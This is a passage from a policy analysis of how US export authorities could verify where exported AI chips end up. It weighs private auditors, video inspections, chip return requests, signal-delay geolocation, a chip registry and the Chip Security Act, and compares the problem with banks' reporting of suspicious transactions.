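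The shortage of staff probably explains why BIS investigates chip smuggling slowly, and leadership decisions probably explain why it acted so late against Megaspeed. The public evidence does not show whether those decisions were improper. Congress could learn a lot from a list of the 50 or 60 investigations that gives the date each one stopped, who stopped it and the reason given at the time. If most of them ended because no agent was free, the bureau needs the 290 agents it has requested, but if many ended soon after a meeting with Nvidia, new agents would face the same obstacle.

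## Could private auditors or checks built into chips do part of the work?

BIS does not have to do all the checking itself. A seller, a hired inspector or software on the chip can often be used to find out where a server is more cheaply than sending a federal agent. Avellar and Grunewald collected ten methods they thought could be in use within about a year, with existing technology and legal powers. BIS could carry them out or leave them to exporters or to private auditors it accredits, although no accreditation system exists yet.

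The table leaves out physical inspections and the methods for checking how customers use computing power.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | A way to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents for a sample of chips | Low | Forge the documents |
| More thorough KYC checks | Medium | Hide the owner where commercial databases have no data |
| Audits of KYC checks | Medium | Leave a customer off the list for auditing |
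| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Replace the feed with AI-generated video |
| Video walkthroughs | Medium | The same, though it is harder when the auditor gives directions |
| Requests to return a chip | High | Send a replica, or another chip with the right serial number |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | Tamper with the signal or the servers that measure it |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments, not test results, and are best read as a rough ranking. "High" means that state-backed buyers, companies that use shell firms, and professional brokers would find a method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated actor has a way around it. By those definitions, the rating for signal delay looks too high, because the paper describes several ways for a capable adversary to fool this method.

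### Who checks the seller's checks?

For sales that BIS defines as high-risk, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers collect the buyer's full ownership structure, the names of its directors and main shareholders, and the address where the chips will run. Commercial software would then search company records for links to listed parties, but this check too would fail where company registers are closed.

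An independent auditor would confirm that the seller had made these checks. BIS would set a threshold, such as a certain number of chips bought within 12 months, and the seller would upload an auditor's report on every customer above it. BIS would use software to compare the reports with licenses and export filings and find customers without a required report. Without this comparison, a seller could avoid an audit by not mentioning the customer.

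This comparison would miss servers that go straight from Taiwan to a country where they need no license, because they leave neither record. BIS would also have to build the online platform that receives the reports. Its present case system can't alert supervisors to overdue inspections, so one year seems optimistic for this part of the plan.

Auditors also depend on what companies give them. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are essentially companies' statements about themselves, and that people who plan to divert goods will not admit it. An audit is more useful when the seller already had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. An auditor with no stake in the sale might have questioned Megaspeed's unclear ownership, which Nvidia let pass in its own review.

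### Who would pay the auditors?

Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald proposed a broader role for private auditors in March 2026. Grunewald explains in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that the importer would hire and pay an audit firm to look for diversion, mainly through random visits to data centers. BIS would accredit the firms and approve their audit plans. The auditors could be accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV, chip manufacturers or new specialists.

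BIS could make an audit a condition of a license. It could also create a license exception for buyers that hire an approved auditor. That exception would probably appeal to honest data center operators in the five countries where chips have needed a license since November 2026. Neither approach covers sales that need no license.

Grunewald gives these estimates for every million chips under audit:

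- Auditors would make about 70 inspections a month, visiting sites with more chips more often.
- They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months.
- The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of what the chips cost to buy.

That comes to 840 inspections a year, at roughly $3,000 each. The price seems low for a trip abroad by someone qualified to examine AI servers, although a local employee of an inspection company might do the job for that much. Even at $30,000 a visit, the program would cost only $25 per chip each year. Five million chips would need 4,200 inspections a year, more than twice the number of end-use checks BIS made worldwide in 2025 for all products. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald.

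The proposal would still need government staff. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three people could set up the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. That is far fewer than the 290 additional agents BIS wants, but those agents would also investigate what the auditors found.

### What stops an auditor from pleasing its client?

An importer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one, and an auditor that finds missing chips may lose the contract. BIS could penalize a firm that failed to carry out its approved audit plan. This would work against an auditor that skipped a visit, but less well against one that made the visit and accepted a weak explanation for an empty rack.

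Good evidence on this problem comes from outside export controls. In a 2013 study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in that group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

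BIS could copy these measures. Importers would pay a fee per chip into a fund, and BIS would assign an auditor from its list and repeat a small share of the inspections. This would reduce the price competition that Aarne and Grunewald hope will make audits cheaper, but at these prices it matters more that audits are honest. Manufacturers are the least convincing candidates for auditor. Nvidia, for example, could lose future sales if it reported unfavorably on its own customers.

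### Video inspections and returned chips

An auditor can inspect a data center by video instead of traveling to it. In one version, the data center installs fixed cameras, each in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. A digital certificate in each camera's hardware identifies which camera made a recording. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in housings that reveal tampering, but these cameras are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial camera that seemed suitable, though they could not confirm that it records its location or the time.

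In the other version, an employee walks through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions. The auditor may ask the employee to show a particular rack, open a server, or hold up a code. These unpredictable requests make it harder to use an old recording or generate a convincing fake.

Both kinds of video inspection cover only buildings that the auditor knows about. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where their early focus on particular facilities contributed to their failure to detect a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A camera in Johor could show that a rack is empty, but not where its servers went.

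With return requests, owners would send chips to inspectors instead of inspectors traveling to the chips. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine it and send it back. An owner that had sold some of its chips could not know which serial number BIS would pick next.

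The deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so an organized smuggler could sometimes get a chip back from Shenzhen within two days. The method is probably useful mainly because doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky.

The burden on owners may be larger than Avellar and Grunewald expect. They think it would be small because data centers already replace failed chips, but a server usually holds eight chips that work together, and in Nvidia's newest racks several processors share a liquid-cooled tray, so removing one can idle others. They suggest that BIS could lend out replacements. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald would consider starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

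### How signal delay shows where a chip is

The delay method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key, which lets a chip prove its identity. The check would work like this:

1. The chip's maker updates the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, so that the chip can answer location checks.
2. The maker sets up trusted "landmark" servers at known places near major data centers.
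3. BIS asks the exporter or the user to start a check, and a landmark server sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
5. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

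If a chip in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it can be at most 300 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. The faster reply rules out China, though it does not show which building the chip is in.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or just on a congested network nearby. The chip also needs time to sign the number. The server can subtract a known signing time, but an unpredictable delay of 20 milliseconds makes the distance uncertain by 2,000 kilometers.

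BIS would therefore have to decide how slow a reply it will accept. If it allowed 30 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, a chip in Shenzhen with an unusually direct cable connection might pass the check. A limit of 10 milliseconds would prevent that but wrongly flag more honest operators with poor connections. Placing more servers close to data centers allows a tighter limit, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks near places with a high risk of diversion. An adversary could still try to take over a landmark server, or extract a chip's key and use it on another machine near the server to reply in the chip's place.

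Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the server cost would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. Developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100.

The method does not work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network. If a smuggler takes servers from a warehouse in Malaysia and never connects them to a landmark server, there will be no suspicious reply to detect. The same would have been true of the servers that Megaspeed kept in boxes. (A federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed facilitated the diversion of AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company has denied wrongdoing.) BIS could set a date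 by which every chip must first respond, but construction delays would cause many law-abiding customers to miss it.

The method also can't detect a Chinese company that rents a chip in Johor, because the chip really is in Johor.

### What would a central registry add?

If a chip doesn't respond to a check, BIS needs to know whom to ask about it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry that lists each chip's serial number and owner, and they mention registering chips at specific locations to make evasion harder. The registry would track a chip through later sales, which BIS's current records don't do.

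A registry would make the other methods more useful. BIS could choose serial numbers from it for return requests, and inspectors would not have to rely on the operator's own list. If two data center operators claimed the same serial number, at least one would have to explain the discrepancy. Investigators who found an H100 in Shenzhen could start by looking up its last registered owner. With a registry, BIS could have answered Malaysia when it asked the United States who was importing Nvidia's chips, at least for companies that had registered.

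A dishonest owner could sell chips without recording the sale. But the chips would stay registered in its name, so it would have to account for them at the next check. A shell company could dissolve before then, which is a good reason to register the data center's operator as well as the buyer.

Resales between foreign companies are harder to cover. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would cooperate. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft text for a related duty, an "AI chip notification requirement" in the EAR. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to track chip inventories and use geolocation. They consider the firmware upgrade a well-defined technical problem, but think it is much messier to track chips through export controls and verify that owners have retired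 old ones. That seems right, since a registry depends on thousands of owners reporting honestly for years.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has already developed software that could do part of this work. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The location feature uses communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips. Installing the software is optional, so a smuggler can choose not to.

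The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

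According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the department could choose location signals, facility inspections or statements by companies as the bill's "mechanism," so it need not be hardware. The bill's effect would depend heavily on that choice, because if a signed statement is enough, smugglers will sign it, as they already sign end-use certificates.

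Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" inspections in the March text need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for each one. The department could fix this in its regulations without another law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's technical staff had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Both claims could be true if Nvidia can do what smaller chipmakers can't, or if the association doubts that the checks would work reliably. Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible.

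Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, but the Act was not law as of 9 December 2026. A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on 8 December, which would require businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week. The Business Times reported that the package includes the Chip Security Act and expected Congress to pass the package within days. But Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) noted that the House and Senate had each released a version and still had differences to settle.

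The same defense bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official. That would address the rentals that a location check cannot detect.

### False alarms, privacy and lost customers

Automatic checks can create more work than they save if BIS has to investigate every alarm. Suppose a million chips each undergo a location check once a month, and 0.1 percent of the checks fail for innocent reasons, such as a broken cable or outdated firmware. That would produce 1,000 false alarms a month, or 12,000 a year, more than six times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in 2025.

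BIS wouldn't have to investigate every failed signal-delay test if someone else dealt with the easy cases. Software can repeat the test and group the failures, since one broken cable may make every chip in a hall fail. An auditor can then contact the operator or ask for a video walkthrough, and visit if the answers are unsatisfactory. Avellar and Grunewald suggest layering checks this way, with signal delay as the first line of detection. BIS would still have to investigate the remaining cases, and those investigations could stall after an auditor's visit, as they can after an agent visits a suspect company.

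Security is a more serious concern. Any new way to communicate with a chip gives hackers something to attack, and thieves and foreign intelligence agencies could use a registry to find out who owns valuable chips. Supporters can reply that a location check needs to transmit only a signed number, not the customer's data. That answers the privacy concern fairly well for the check, but not for the registry, which would contain sensitive information even if nobody ever accessed a chip. BIS could limit the damage from a leak by storing serial numbers separately from owners' names.

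Foreign customers may not believe these assurances. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A legal requirement to report a chip's location would make it harder for Nvidia to give that reassurance, even though a location check cannot turn a chip off. Some buyers would consider Huawei's chips instead.

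Some industry groups have worried that the bill would hamper sales abroad. Companies that support it reject this in a letter described in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, arguing that sellers could supply countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would move on to China. An earlier draft of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), likewise anticipated "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. A data center that now waits two months for a license could find a location check worth accepting in exchange for faster shipments. But the draft described looser controls only as a possibility, so customers might get the checks without the faster shipments.

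Small buyers would pay more per chip. Aarne and Grunewald's estimate for audits and the highest estimate for landmark servers together come to $15 per chip each year, which is little for a $30,000 chip. But an auditor's trip costs about the same for a small site, so a university with eight chips would pay about $375 per chip for one $3,000 visit. BIS could exempt small sites from visits and rely on the location check, which costs almost nothing for each additional chip.

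### What happened when banks took on this work?

American banks have done similar work for decades. They must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting them. They may not tell the customer, and the law protects them from lawsuits over the reports. In fiscal year 2023 FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from banks and other financial businesses.

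The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed roughly 640,000 suspicious activity reports. They employed more than 14,000 people to prevent money laundering and comply with sanctions, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. At the median institution among those that kept track, 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

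Only one alert in 25 became a report. If the 4 percent rate held for all the reports, about 25,600 led to an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. Dividing the whole budget by those inquiries gives nearly $94,000 per inquiry, although the budget also paid for identity checks and other work.

The 4 percent understates how much the authorities use the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports in their work from 2015 through 2018. Nobody has a good figure for the share of reports that helped solve a case. It is also hard to say how many are wasted, because a report that looks useless today may help identify a suspect in five years.

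The banks' experience shows that private companies can monitor far more activity than a government agency could. But banks also report too much, because they can face large fines for missing a money launderer and rarely face consequences for filing an unnecessary report. Chip sellers would do the same if BIS penalized only failures to report, and BIS's broadest red flags would let them justify a report on almost any large order.

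Chips are harder to monitor than bank accounts for several reasons. A bank holds the customer's account and sees money arrive and leave, while a chip seller may lose contact with the customer after delivery. A cloud provider is more like a bank, because it can watch the account and close it. Banks need permission to operate and government examiners inspect them regularly, but anyone can set up a company to resell servers. Most countries require their own banks to report suspicious transactions, but governments such as Singapore's are not obliged to enforce American export rules.

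In other respects, chips are easier to monitor than money. A few thousand large sites probably hold most of them, so BIS would not need millions of reports. If auditors watched 3,000 sites and found an unexplained problem at 5 percent of them each year, BIS would receive 150 reports a year, and someone could visit each site and count the chips. An investigator who receives a bank report usually has no such simple test, because stolen money in an account looks the same as any other money.
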